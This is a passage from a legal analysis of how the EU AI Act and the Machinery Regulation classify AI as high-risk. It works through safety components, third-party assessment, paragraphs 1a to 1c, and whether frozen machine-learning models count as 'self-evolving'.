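| (j) | How large and how likely the benefits are, including improvements in product safety |
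| (k) | Whether existing EU law already offers redress and effective ways to prevent the harm |

The criteria on autonomy, override and reversibility resemble the questions an assessor would ask about monitorability. Two systems with the same purpose may differ greatly on criterion (d) if one gives advice and the other acts on its own. Criterion (i) is strict, because outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. The list omits learning after sale, opacity and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, though any of these could raise the concerns in criterion (e).

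The Act does not assign weights to the criteria, so a manufacturer could not confidently use them to predict how its own system would be classified. This is less of a problem than it could be, because the Commission applies the criteria to a whole category of systems and the manufacturer only has to read the resulting list. The Commission does the slow, uncertain weighing once, and thousands of providers get a fairly clear answer.

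But the power is narrow. The Commission cannot use it to add a new area, even if systems there are dangerous. To remove a use, it must find that the use no longer poses significant risks and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. The power also does not cover AI in regulated products, which Article 6(1) covers by referring to existing product laws. EU machinery law has its own criteria for amending its list of machines. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left the criteria unchanged.

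### Whether the AI Act follows risk closely enough

Ebers argues that the AI Act is not truly risk-based, because it sorts systems by predefined categories instead of assessing the actual risk of each. A tool that finds duplicate records can fall under Annex III because of where an organisation uses it. Its provider can show under Article 6(3) that it poses no significant risk, but must document the reasons. A robot that chats with elderly people in care may be subject to few requirements under the Act if it is not a medical device, even though it could affect their health. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research, which Ebers states was independent.

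These are real classification errors, but assessing every system individually would create others. A provider would have to do much of the work of a risk assessment just to find out whether the law required one, and careless providers would be the most likely to conclude that it did not. Ebers would keep the list and have the Commission improve it through its powers to issue guidelines and amend the annex.

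Ebers also objects that lawmakers chose the categories with little evidence and never explained how the criteria in Article 7(2) led to the original list. The Commission acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Lawmakers could hardly have waited for good accident statistics, because people would have been injured in the meantime. But they could have explained their choices, and without an explanation it is harder to tell when a category has become outdated.

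Ebers's case is weaker on benefits. Ebers notes that criterion (j) already includes them but wants the Commission to weigh them separately against the risks. A large benefit is a good reason to allow a risky product onto the market, as medical device law does when the benefits outweigh the risks, but a much weaker reason to let the product go unchecked.

Ebers also objects that predictable software has to meet the same requirements as machine learning if both serve the same high-risk use. The Act already makes some distinctions within the high-risk class, since its full rules on data quality apply only to systems trained on data, and its rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that continue to learn. Ebers suggests that Commission guidelines could take this further, so that what a provider has to prove would depend on the technique it uses, while classification would still depend on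 the product's use. This seems a better role for technical properties than deciding the class, because a provider could not escape the class by changing its technique.

### When providers calculate their own risk

Case-by-case assessment also needs an agreed way to calculate risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) find in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that neither the Commission's impact assessment nor its later guidelines provide one. Each part of the Act's definition of risk leaves room for choice.

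The probability depends on what the provider counts. A device may have only a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone per use, but if customers use it 10 million times a year, about ten injuries can be expected annually. A provider might also put the probability at zero because it has recorded no injuries, but accepting that estimate would reward it for recording as little as possible. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever method gives a lower risk class.

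Combining probability with severity raises a further problem. The most familiar method is expected risk, which multiplies the probability *P* of each possible harm *E* by its severity *s* and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*)

Suppose a rare failure has a severity of 1,000,000 and a probability of one in 10 million, while a common nuisance has a severity of 10 and a probability of one in ten. Their expected risks are 0.1 and 1, so ranking by expected risk puts the nuisance first. A regulator taking what Gasiola and colleagues call a severity-first approach would first identify the systems that could do grave harm and only then assess how likely that harm is. They argue that the Act implies this order and also balances risks against a system's purpose and the burden of regulation. This is a partial answer to Ebers, since it places the weighing of benefits in the lawmakers'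 choice of categories.

Their evidence for the severity-first reading comes from the Act's prohibitions and Annex III, so it is weaker support for applying that reading to AI in products. The approach still suits physical products, because a manufacturer can usually identify the worst injury a machine could cause long before it can show how rarely that injury will happen. But severity cannot be the only test, because almost any powerful machine could kill someone. A product made safe by a simple, well-proven guard should be able to stay out of the high-risk class, but a manufacturer's own estimate that serious injury is very unlikely should not be enough to keep a product out.

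### Domain or architecture

AI agents make it harder to choose between a rule based on use and one based on properties, because one design can do many jobs. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that screens CVs with one that summarises meeting notes. Both may consist of the same language model connected to software tools, but the Act classifies the CV agent as high-risk and subjects the other only to transparency duties. According to Nannini and colleagues, the classification depends on the agent's domain, the actions it takes outside its own software, and whose rights those actions affect.

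Classifying by domain makes sense because a bad summary and an unfair rejection do different amounts of harm. A rule based on architecture would have to treat the agents that produced them alike if they shared an architecture. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent's risk also depends on its tools and permissions, which can change while its stated purpose stays the same. For example, a factory might use an agent for "maintenance support", at first only to draft work orders and later to restart machines as well. A mistake could then crush somebody's hand, even though the agent's stated purpose is still maintenance support.

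Companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms have a related problem, because they may not know how customers will use their products. Nannini and colleagues advise them to exclude high-risk uses by both contract and technical means, or to design for the most demanding use they can reasonably foresee. Technical limits deserve more weight than contractual ones, since a platform that cannot send commands to machinery is safer than one whose terms of service forbid customers to connect it to machinery.

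Recent laws in California and New York, described by Gardhouse and colleagues, avoid having to predict how AI will be used by classifying developers instead. They impose extra duties on large developers of advanced AI. A developer's size is easy to check and hard to disguise, but such a rule misses highly capable agents from smaller companies. It would work poorly for product safety, because a small workshop can build a machine as dangerous as one from a large manufacturer.

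The factory agent is a reason to test for capability. A useful test would be whether the system can move machinery, release energy or give a treatment without a person approving each action. That is easier to check than opacity and should go out of date more slowly than a list of training techniques. A vending machine would also meet this test, so lawmakers should add it only for kinds of product that could kill or seriously injure someone. For those products, missing a hazard is most likely worse than doing the extra assessments.

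## Applying the EU AI Act's test to a product

To apply Article 6(1) of the AI Act to AI in a product, the provider has to establish what the AI is for, what would happen if it failed, and how strictly the product is checked under existing law. The system's capabilities and how it learned are not part of the test. The European Parliament and Council kept this approach in the amending law of July 2026, but rewrote the definition of a safety component and added paragraphs 1a, 1b and 1c to Article 6.

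The amended test has five steps:

1. Check that the software is an AI system as the Act defines it.
2. Find out whether one of the product laws listed in Annex I covers the product.
3. Decide whether the AI is itself the product or a safety component of one.
4. For a safety component, check whether paragraph 1a excludes it and, if so, whether paragraph 1b brings it back.
5. Find out whether the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment, and whether risks to health and safety are among the reasons (paragraph 1c).

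A system that drops out at any step after the first may still be high-risk under Annex III's list of uses.

### Product laws in Annex I

Annex I lists laws rather than products. Section A now contains eleven laws, which cover toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, and in vitro diagnostics. Section B contains the laws on vehicles, trains, aircraft and marine equipment, and has included the law on machinery since July 2026. A high-risk system in a Section A product must meet the AI Act's own requirements. For a system in a Section B product, Article 6(1) still determines whether it is high-risk, but the detailed requirements must come from the sector's own law.

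Radio equipment law covers almost anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so most connected household products pass this step. The European Commission confirms in its draft guidelines of May 2026 that consumer products are not exempt. AI can be high-risk however it reaches the customer, including as a software update, an add-on or a remote service.

### The product itself or a safety component

An AI system counts as the product itself if a company sells it independently, it has its own intended purpose, and one of the Annex I laws regulates it directly. Some medical software meets these conditions. Such a system does not have to be a safety component, so its provider can go straight to checking whether it needs a third-party assessment.

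Any other AI system can be high-risk under this test only if it is a safety component. Article 3(14) gives two ways to qualify as one, and the provider has to use this definition even if the product's own law defines "safety component" differently.

A component qualifies by purpose if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The Parliament and Council added this explanation in 2026. A vision system that stops a robot when somebody enters its work area has a safety function, as does a system that monitors gas levels and triggers a shutdown. The European Commission's draft also includes AI that predicts when a part needs replacing, if a worn part could hurt someone, and AI that only supervises another safety device.

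A component also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. Failures include missed detections, false alarms, late outputs, loss of function and gradual drift in performance. The danger must be more than theoretical. Financial loss, damage to a company's reputation and inconvenience do not count, but psychological trauma does if it significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary tasks. A toy that converses with children might qualify if a malfunction could cause such trauma.

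The failure test limits the provider's control over the result because its evidence comes from the system's architecture and an analysis of how the system can fail, which careful wording cannot change. The evidence for a safety function comes mostly from manuals and marketing, which the provider writes.

The Commission's example of a crop sprayer suggests that a system can count as failing under this test without breaking down. The sprayer's AI chooses which parts of a field to treat, perhaps only to save chemicals, and the danger is that it does not adequately account for people nearby. If its designers never trained it to detect people, it would be working as designed even when it sprayed someone. The Commission therefore seems to treat a design omission as a failure, which would also cover the warehouse robot with the incomplete reward.

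### What paragraphs 1a and 1b change

Paragraph 1a excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety".

Together, paragraphs 1a and 1b change the classification only of convenience features whose failure would damage property without endangering anyone. Paragraph 1a does not affect a system with a safety function, because such a system is not used solely for non-safety purposes. A convenience feature that could injure somebody by failing still counts as a safety component under paragraph 1b. A feature whose failure would harm nobody and damage nothing was never a safety component.

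| Purpose of the AI | Worst result of a failure | Under Article 3(14) alone | With paragraphs 1a and 1b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Any harm to people or property | Safety component | Safety component |
| Convenience or optimisation | Injury | Safety component | Safety component |
| Convenience or optimisation | Damage to property only | Safety component | Unclear |
| Convenience or optimisation | Discomfort or higher bills | Not a safety component | Not a safety component |

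Suppose the AI in a gas boiler saves energy by turning the heating down when a house is empty. During a cold week it turns the heating down too far, and the pipes freeze and burst. The house floods, but nobody is home to be hurt. The definition in Article 3(14) covers this AI because its failure endangers property. But its only purpose is to save energy, so paragraph 1a appears to exclude it, and paragraph 1b mentions health and safety but not property.

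Read literally, the amendment therefore takes the controller out of the high-risk class. On a broader reading, paragraph 1b is shorthand for the definition's full phrase, "health and safety of persons or property". The European Parliament and Council give some support to the broader reading in recital 7 of the amending law by describing the aim as covering only systems that could harm people or property. But paragraphs 1a and 1b would then leave the definition unchanged, which may be acceptable because the stated reason for the change was to make the definition clearer. The broader reading seems closer to what the lawmakers intended, and a cautious provider would follow it until the EU's Court of Justice settles the matter.

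Under the literal reading, whether the controller is a safety component can also depend, oddly, on how the company advertises its boiler. If the company advertised frost protection as a feature, the controller would have a safety function because it would be meant to reduce a risk to property. A controller not sold as frost protection could flood the same house in the same way and would not be a safety component.

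The word "would" in paragraph 1b could cause a similar argument, because the Commission wrote "could" in its draft. To endanger people is to put them at risk. A lift door that closes on passengers at the wrong moment therefore endangers them every time, even if, as a provider might argue, it would not usually injure anyone because most passengers step aside.

### Third-party assessment for reasons of safety

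The last step depends on the product's own law. The table shows the main situations.

| What the product law requires | Example | Is the third-party condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| A notified body in every case | Gas appliances and lifts | Yes |
| A notified body, unless the manufacturer follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements | Toys | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
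| No notified body for safety, with or without harmonised standards | Safety of radio equipment | No |
| A notified body or harmonised standards, but only for the use of radio spectrum | Radio performance of the same equipment | No, under paragraph 1c |

Paragraph 1c deals with products that need an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with other radio users. Without it, a provider could have argued over whether a Wi-Fi chip alone made a household appliance meet the condition. In its draft, the European Commission had tried to solve the same problem by excluding radio spectrum from what counts as a safety component. The lawmakers' solution is tidier because the problem comes from why the product needs an assessment, not from what the AI does.

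Paragraph 1c can leave a dangerous product outside the high-risk class. The Commission mentions smart door locks among the household devices whose AI may be a safety component, depending on the design. A lock that fails to open during a fire could kill the people inside. Yet if radio equipment law is the only Annex I law that covers the lock, its manufacturer may check its safety without a notified body, and the lock's AI is not high-risk under Article 6(1). The AI Act relies on lawmakers' earlier decisions about which products need outside scrutiny, and they often made those decisions before the products contained any AI.

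### Five examples from the Commission's draft

The Commission uses the examples in this table to explain what a safety component is. The entries on third-party assessment follow from the product laws.

| Example | Safety component? | Third-party condition met? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance | Yes, if a failure could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion | Yes | Yes |
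| Smart thermostat under radio equipment law | No, if a failure means only discomfort or higher bills | No | No |
| AI that controls a lift's doors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that recommends music in a connected toy | No | Yes, on the Commission's reading | No |
| AI that decides where a crop sprayer sprays | Yes, if it could endanger people nearby | Depends on machinery law | Depends on machinery law |

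The gas appliance and the thermostat both save energy, so the distinction between them depends on what the AI controls. The appliance's AI controls how gas burns, while the thermostat's controls when the heating comes on. The European Commission adds that the appliance's AI is a safety component if the product's design allows an AI failure to cause one of these accidents. A manufacturer could therefore try to avoid the classification by adding, for example, a conventional controller that shuts off the burner whenever carbon monoxide rises, regardless of the AI's output. A notified body has to examine the appliance in any case, so it would also judge whether the controller was reliable.

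Under the Commission's draft, the thermostat's AI would be a safety component if the device had a safety function or its failure could endanger someone. Even then, the AI would not be high-risk if only radio equipment law applied. A provider who reads only the part of the draft on safety components could miss this and classify too many products as high-risk.

The lift example shows why lawmakers kept the failure test. A provider may accurately describe its AI as a way to move more passengers per hour, without mentioning safety. But the system also detects obstacles and decides when the doors close, so an error can injure someone. An error in a toy's music recommendations would not, so that AI is not classified as high-risk. The young age of the toy's users does not alone change this result, although the Commission notes that a manufacturer should consider children and vulnerable users when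 judging what a failure could do.

The crop sprayer's AI meets the safety component test, but it is high-risk only if the sprayer must also be assessed by a third party. Because the sprayer is a machine, machinery law determines whether it must. The Commission contrasts this with AI that forecasts yields or plans irrigation in a farm robot or drone, which is normally not a safety component. That AI would count as one if its failure could endanger someone in the context of the particular product.

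This test is very different from a rule based on technical properties. The thermostat learns a household's routines after sale but is not classified as high-risk, while a lift door controller with a model that doesn't change after sale is.

### Self-certification and the high-risk class

Suppose a company makes a ride-on toy car with AI that brakes before the car reaches a staircase. The AI has a safety function, and toy law covers the car. That law lets the company do all the checking itself if it follows harmonised standards covering every relevant requirement. The company might conclude that the AI cannot be high-risk because the law does not require a third-party assessment.

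Many businesses reasoned this way, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The European Commission rejects the argument in its draft guidelines. It applies the test of whether product law subjects the product to "enhanced regulatory scrutiny", and it counts a duty to follow harmonised standards in return for self-certification as one form of that scrutiny. The manufacturer's choice of assessment procedure does not change the risk class. Otherwise, two identical toy cars could fall into different classes because one manufacturer followed the standards and the other hired a notified body.

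Osborne Clarke considers the Commission's reading much broader than a plain reading of the Act, and the wording gives that view some support. Article 6(1) refers to products that are required to undergo third-party assessment, and in ordinary language a manufacturer that can lawfully avoid an assessment is not required to have one. But recital 15 of the EU's 2025 Toy Safety Regulation supports the Commission, since it says that the choice of procedure should not affect high-risk classification. Article 43(3) of the amended AI Act also supports the Commission, because it provides for manufacturers who rely on harmonised standards for a product that is high-risk under Article 6(1). If relying on those standards removed a product from the high-risk class, there would be no such manufacturers. The Commission's reading therefore seems likely to stand.

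If product law lets manufacturers self-certify a product's safety unconditionally, as it does for radio equipment, the product does not meet the third-party condition.

Under Article 43(3), the toy company does not have to hire a notified body just because its toy contains a high-risk AI system. But to self-certify, it must now also apply harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission has adopted in their place, covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to human oversight.

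Most of those standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard under the Act in October 2026, but it covers the provider's quality management system, which is a separate duty from the requirements the toy company needs to meet. If nothing else were available when the duties begin, the company would need a notified body until the standards were ready, and could then return to self-certification.

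### The draft guidelines and the consultations

Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published its draft on 19 May. The timing explains some of the draft's gaps, because the Parliament and Council had reached a political agreement on the amendments on 7 May but did not sign them until 8 July. Its explanation of a safety function remains useful because it uses almost the same words as the amended definition, but the draft does not discuss paragraphs 1a, 1b and 1c, so it does not resolve the question about property.

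The consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July, one day before the amending law appeared in the Official Journal. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, expects the final guidelines by the end of the year (*EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, 2026), but they do not seem to have appeared by early December. A provider classifying a product now should start from the amended Act and use the draft for its examples.

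Consultations had already influenced the law. The European Parliament and Council report that stakeholders showed a need for clearer rules and easier compliance. The two institutions also concluded that the old definition of a safety component did not let providers tell whether a system qualified. The new definition and paragraph 1a are meant to fix that and to narrow the overly broad wording. Businesses also had reason to contest the Commission's reading of third-party assessment in the 2026 consultation, and Osborne Clarke suggested that those affected respond.

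The thermostat example supports a narrow definition, because a broader one would make the provider spend money on documentation and testing that protected nobody. The argument against a narrow definition is that it depends too much on trusting providers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that raises this concern about a different part of the Act. In it, the civil society organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the most demanding duties for advanced AI models depend on the developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

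Whether a component has a safety function depends on what the provider declares. A market surveillance authority can learn from the manual what a lift door controller is for, but it needs engineers who can examine the design to find out what happens when the controller fails, and the reliability of the failure test depends on that examination.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules for AI in Annex I products apply from 2 August 2028. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a Section A product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that it can limit overlapping duties. Notified bodies that already work under those laws may assess high-risk AI for a transitional period if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

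The rules are more lenient for products already on sale. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 that the date that matters is when the first unit of a type and model went on the market. If a lift company lawfully sells its first AI door controller in July 2028, it may keep selling identical controllers after 2 August without meeting the new requirements. If it significantly changes the design, it must meet them in full. This spares companies from reassessing established products, but it also gives them a reason to launch just before the deadline and put off improvements afterwards.

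### Where the Act deals with technical properties

The procedure starts with the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes autonomy and adaptiveness. As quoted in the European Commission's draft, an AI system operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and it infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. These properties help to separate AI from other software, but the thermostat and the lift door controller can both meet the definition, which does not set a level of autonomy that would make a system high-risk.

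Providers must address unpredictability once a system is classified as high-risk, but unpredictability alone does not put a system in that class. In recital 37 of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council list unpredictable model behaviour among the risks that the requirements for high-risk systems address, along with bias, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. The provider of a lift door controller therefore has to deal with unpredictability however well the controller has performed in trials, while an unpredictable music recommender stays outside the class. Some technical properties can still affect classification indirectly. The Commission counts drift and instability as forms of failure, so a provider has to consider them when assessing what a failure could do.

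A high-risk system's technical properties also help determine who may assess it. Annex XIV, which the amending law added, lists codes for what each notified body is competent to assess. One group of codes refers to product laws, another to biometric systems such as face recognition, and a third, shown here, to the technology.

| Code | Type of AI system |
|---|---|
| AIH 0101 | Systems based on written rules, stored knowledge, search or optimisation |
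| AIH 0201 to 0204 | Machine learning on structured data, signals and audio, text, or images and video |
| AIH 0205 | Machine learning systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

A notified body assessing a lift door controller with a camera would need the code for lifts, AIP 0104, and the code for images and video, AIH 0204. If the controller also learned from its environment, AIH 0205 would be relevant too. Using technical properties this way is sensible because engineers who know how to test a fixed image classifier may not know how to test a system that acts over long sequences or changes after sale. The Commission can also update the codes as technology changes, without reopening the classification of every product.

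The wording of the codes is less satisfactory. "Learn from their environment" could mean reinforcement learning or learning after sale, and Annex XIV does not define the phrase. Reinforcement learning may be the more natural meaning, since the neighbouring codes describe how systems are built and what data they process. The ambiguity matters because a notified body needs different skills for each. Agentic AI is also hard to place. It falls under a code for technologies that the other codes do not cover, yet many agents run on general-purpose models, which have their own code.

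The codes matter only when a notified body takes part. If the toy company eventually certifies its own car under harmonised standards, nobody outside the company will have to show that they can test the car's AI before it goes on sale. The quality of the standards will then matter more, particularly for systems that learn. Machinery has no product code in Annex XIV because lawmakers moved it to Section B. Its own law treats learning very differently, since learning can help put a product in the stricter class under that law.

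## Applying a test based on learning: EU machinery law

Unlike the AI Act, EU machinery law makes learning part of the test for stricter duties. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires a notified body to examine any system that performs a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a model that stopped learning before sale is subject to the stricter duties.

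The phrase appears in Annex I, which lists the products that need more than the ordinary checks. Part A has six entries, and a notified body must always take part in checking these products. Point 5 covers safety components that companies sell separately, such as a camera that detects people near a machine. Point 6 covers machines with such a system built in, though the notified body then examines only that system. The other four entries include vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. Part B has 19 entries, including circular saws, metal presses and chainsaws. Their manufacturers can do the checks themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement.

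### From "AI systems" to "self-evolving behaviour"

The old Machinery Directive had a similar list, based on what a product was for or how critical its protective function was. In 2021 the European Commission proposed two new entries, one for software that ensures safety functions, including AI systems, and one for machinery with built-in AI systems that ensure safety functions. A notified body would have had to assess every product on the list. The Commission had concerns about assessing machine learning before sale. It also pointed out that the old law assumed every mobile machine had a driver or operator, and set no requirements for machines without one.

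The final law is narrower. Part B lets manufacturers of most listed products certify their own work. Recital 55 limits the third-party requirement for safety software to self-evolving systems, excluding software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. Ordinary safety software still appears in Annex II, a list of examples of safety components, but being on that list does not require assessment by a notified body.

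According to Recital 54, learning has its own entries because new ways of designing machinery may carry higher risks whatever the machine is for. The recital gives self-evolving systems as an example, because their "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" might make harm considerably more likely and more severe. All four characteristics also appear in the Commission's 2020 report on AI and product safety. Connectivity is a weak reason for singling out learning, since a laser scanner with fixed code can also have a network connection. The four characteristics don't include change after sale, although the word "self-evolving" suggests that they should.

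Members of the European Parliament backed similar wording. Agence Europe's *MEPs tighten control conditions on AI-driven machines* reports that the member in charge of the bill welcomed safety requirements covering AI systems "with self-determining and evolving behaviour". AI and Annex I then became topics in the talks with national governments, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on machinery and equipment are progressing at technical level*.

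The push for the AI content seems to have come from fewer than half a dozen of the 28 member states in the Commission's expert group on machinery, according to an article from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur that reconstructs the negotiations from public documents. A wider discussion might have exposed the ambiguity in "self-evolving" earlier, though the small number of states behind the entries does not make them wrong.

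### How Article 6 sorts products

The Parliament and Council wrote points 5 and 6 into the law themselves. Article 6 governs how the Commission may amend the list afterwards, and it can be read as a decision procedure:

1. Estimate how serious the risk from a category of products is, by combining the probability and the severity of harm.
2. Check the estimate against past injuries, defects that market surveillance authorities have found, known accidents and near misses, and at least four years of accident data.
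3. If the risk is not serious, leave the category off the list.
4. If the risk is serious, put the category in Part A if it meets at least one of four conditions, and otherwise in Part B.

The first step uses six criteria: the nature of the hazard, the severity of the harm and whether it is reversible, the number of people it could affect, how often and how long people face the hazard, the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm, and, for safety components, how likely a failure is to have serious consequences. Most of these criteria indicate a high risk for a device that stops a robot arm when somebody comes near. The arm can crush a hand, people may work beside it all day, and they have almost no time to react if the device fails. This is true whether or not the device learned its task.

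Learning makes a difference at the last step, where the Commission chooses between Part A and Part B.

| Condition for Part A | Does a learned person detector meet it? |
|---|---|
| (a) No harmonised standards or common specifications cover the relevant requirements | Yes, for now |
| (b) Risks remain after protective measures, and accident data show similar serious accidents recurring | Probably not, because few such detectors are in use |
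| (c) Manufacturers keep misapplying the standards, and market surveillance has not led to much improvement | No, because suitable standards do not exist yet |
| (d) There is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for new machinery or technologies | Yes |

Condition (d) makes unpredictability a legal ground for stricter treatment. None of the AI Act's criteria for extending its list of high-risk uses does this as directly. Condition (d) is also why two devices with the same job can fall in different parts of Annex I. A worker is in just as much danger when a conventional detector fails as when a learning-based one does, but engineers have established methods for estimating how often a conventional detector will fail.

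German safety experts have described this uncertainty. KAN (2021), which represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, considered a control system that uses machine learning to keep people away from moving parts. It warned that designers of such systems often cannot satisfactorily explain the system's behaviour, even afterwards. According to DGUV Forum (2025), the journal of Germany's accident insurers, classical methods cannot rigorously prove that AI is safe. The systems are deterministic at their core, but often look unpredictable from outside because they are sensitive to tiny changes in conditions. Both arguments apply to frozen models as much as to those that keep learning.

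Almost any new technology would meet the threshold of "a degree of uncertainty". But the Commission must first find a serious risk, so it could not use condition (d) to put a fruit-sorting camera behind a locked guard into Part A. If engineers develop reliable ways to assess learned detectors and standards bodies write them down, the Commission can also move the category to Part B. Because the stricter treatment can end once the reason for it is gone, this is a better way to use a technical property than a permanent rule against it.

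The evidence for the second step is much weaker. Member states had to supply their first accident data by 20 July 2025, and the European Commission (2025) told its expert group that it would then have a year to analyse the data and propose any amendments. In November 2025, data from nine countries were still missing, according to *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting* by CECE, which represents construction equipment manufacturers.

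The Commission hired a contractor, CSIL, to combine the national data with employment statistics, interviews and questionnaires. The national records were inconsistent, gave few details and mostly covered accidents at work, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Commission had hoped to include other accidents from a European injury database, but the data structures were incompatible. Governments and other participants asked for the cause of each accident, in particular whether the machine was at fault. In April 2026 the study's method for turning the legal criteria into measurable indicators was still being developed, according to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*.

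These gaps matter even more for machine learning. A record of a robot striking a worker may not mention that a neural network was supposed to stop the robot. If nobody investigates the cause, the accident counts against robots in general but provides no evidence for or against learned safety functions.

### Whether "self-evolving" includes frozen models

"Self-evolving" can be read narrowly, to cover only systems that can change their own behaviour after sale, or broadly, to cover any system that acquired its behaviour through machine learning, even if the manufacturer then froze the model. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the vast majority of AI systems in use have frozen models. The choice of reading therefore determines whether points 5 and 6 cover only a few products or nearly every safety function developed through machine learning.

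The wording favours the narrow reading, because a frozen model does not evolve, let alone by itself. Lawmakers who wanted to include all machine learning could have written "using machine learning approaches" without "self-evolving". Elsewhere in the Regulation, "self-evolving" also seems to refer to change over time. Under Annex III, which contains the essential requirements, manufacturers must assess hazards that may arise during a machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour.

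The stated reasons favour the broad reading, because data dependency and opacity are as much a problem in a frozen network as in one that keeps learning. The narrow reading would also leave the class almost empty, and it would be strange for lawmakers to have written two entries for products that hardly anyone would make. Annex III requires manufacturers to prevent a machine from changing its own settings or rules, including during a "learning phase", if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. A safety function that keeps learning can therefore comply only if nothing it learns could be dangerous, and few manufacturers are likely to attempt that.

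Recital 55 could support either side. It excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network fits the first half because it can no longer learn, but it fits the second half less well because its developers trained it and never wrote out the rule it follows.

The narrow reading is more natural, but the broad reading better explains why the entries exist. The EU's Court of Justice considers a law's purpose as well as its wording, so a manufacturer cannot safely rely on either reading. A manufacturer that wrongly assumes the broad reading pays for an unnecessary assessment, while one that wrongly assumes the narrow reading may have to withdraw machines it sold without a compulsory certificate.

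#### What interested parties want

Intertek supports the broad reading, arguing that the law applies based on a system's capability to adapt, regardless of when the learning took place. It includes pre-trained neural networks and frozen reinforcement learning policies. It refers to research and expert interpretations but does not identify them. Intertek also advertises its machinery and AI assessment services on the same page, and the broad reading would bring testing companies more customers. Despite this commercial interest, its argument has some support in recital 54.

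Four associations representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment asked the Commission to postpone the assessment rules for points 5 and 6. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), they asked for a delay until at least 24 months after the Commission's official guide had settled what the points mean. They argued that safety functions belong to the deeper layers of a machine's architecture, so misunderstanding the scope could affect the whole design. They did not say whether frozen models should count. Manufacturers also have a financial interest in a delay, since they would pay for the assessments.

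The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay. It considers Annex I clear and says it covers machines that use AI as a safety function, which is close to the broad reading. It objected that nobody knew when the guide would be ready, and that the guide can clarify the law but not add to it. It also disagreed that notified bodies must wait for standards. National authorities can accredit these bodies by reviewing their procedures, checking their staff's competence and watching demonstrations on test models.

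The manufacturers later dropped the request. A new joint call in January, presented in CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), concerned only cybersecurity. *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, by IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking, notes that the associations gave no reason and suggests that they may have wanted to improve their chances of success on cybersecurity.

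#### What the official guide has settled

Experts have had difficulty drafting the guide, which suggests that ETUC is too optimistic about the text. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) gave the work on AI safety functions to a subgroup of 41 members, and planned for three teams to produce drafts by 12 January 2026. In April, the group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) described a "wide variety of positions". The subgroup's leader had therefore written a base proposal for the others to comment on.

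As of October, the AI draft still lacked the Editorial Group's full approval, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Commission's expert group endorsed the first four chapters on 5 November 2026. They cover protection against corruption of software and data, seating and restraint systems, vibrations, and overhead power lines, so they don't settle what "self-evolving" means. The expert group's April minutes don't settle it either, although they describe AI as one of the guide's two priorities.

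The Commission confirmed at the April meeting that even a finished chapter would not bind a court. It could settle the matter more firmly by using its power under Article 6 to amend Annex I. If it thinks frozen networks belong in Part A, it can add a category that names them, provided it finds a serious risk and shows that one of the four conditions applies. An amendment would take longer than a paragraph of guidance, but manufacturers could then find the answer in the law.

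### One detector built in three ways

Suppose a company wants a robot arm to stop when a person approaches. It could use a laser scanner with fixed code that cuts the power whenever something comes within a set distance. It could use a camera and a neural network that it trained before sale and then froze. Or it could let the network keep adjusting its parameters based on camera images from the customer's factory. The table shows how the Machinery Regulation would probably treat each version.

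| Detector | Sold separately | Built into the robot by its manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Part B | Not listed |
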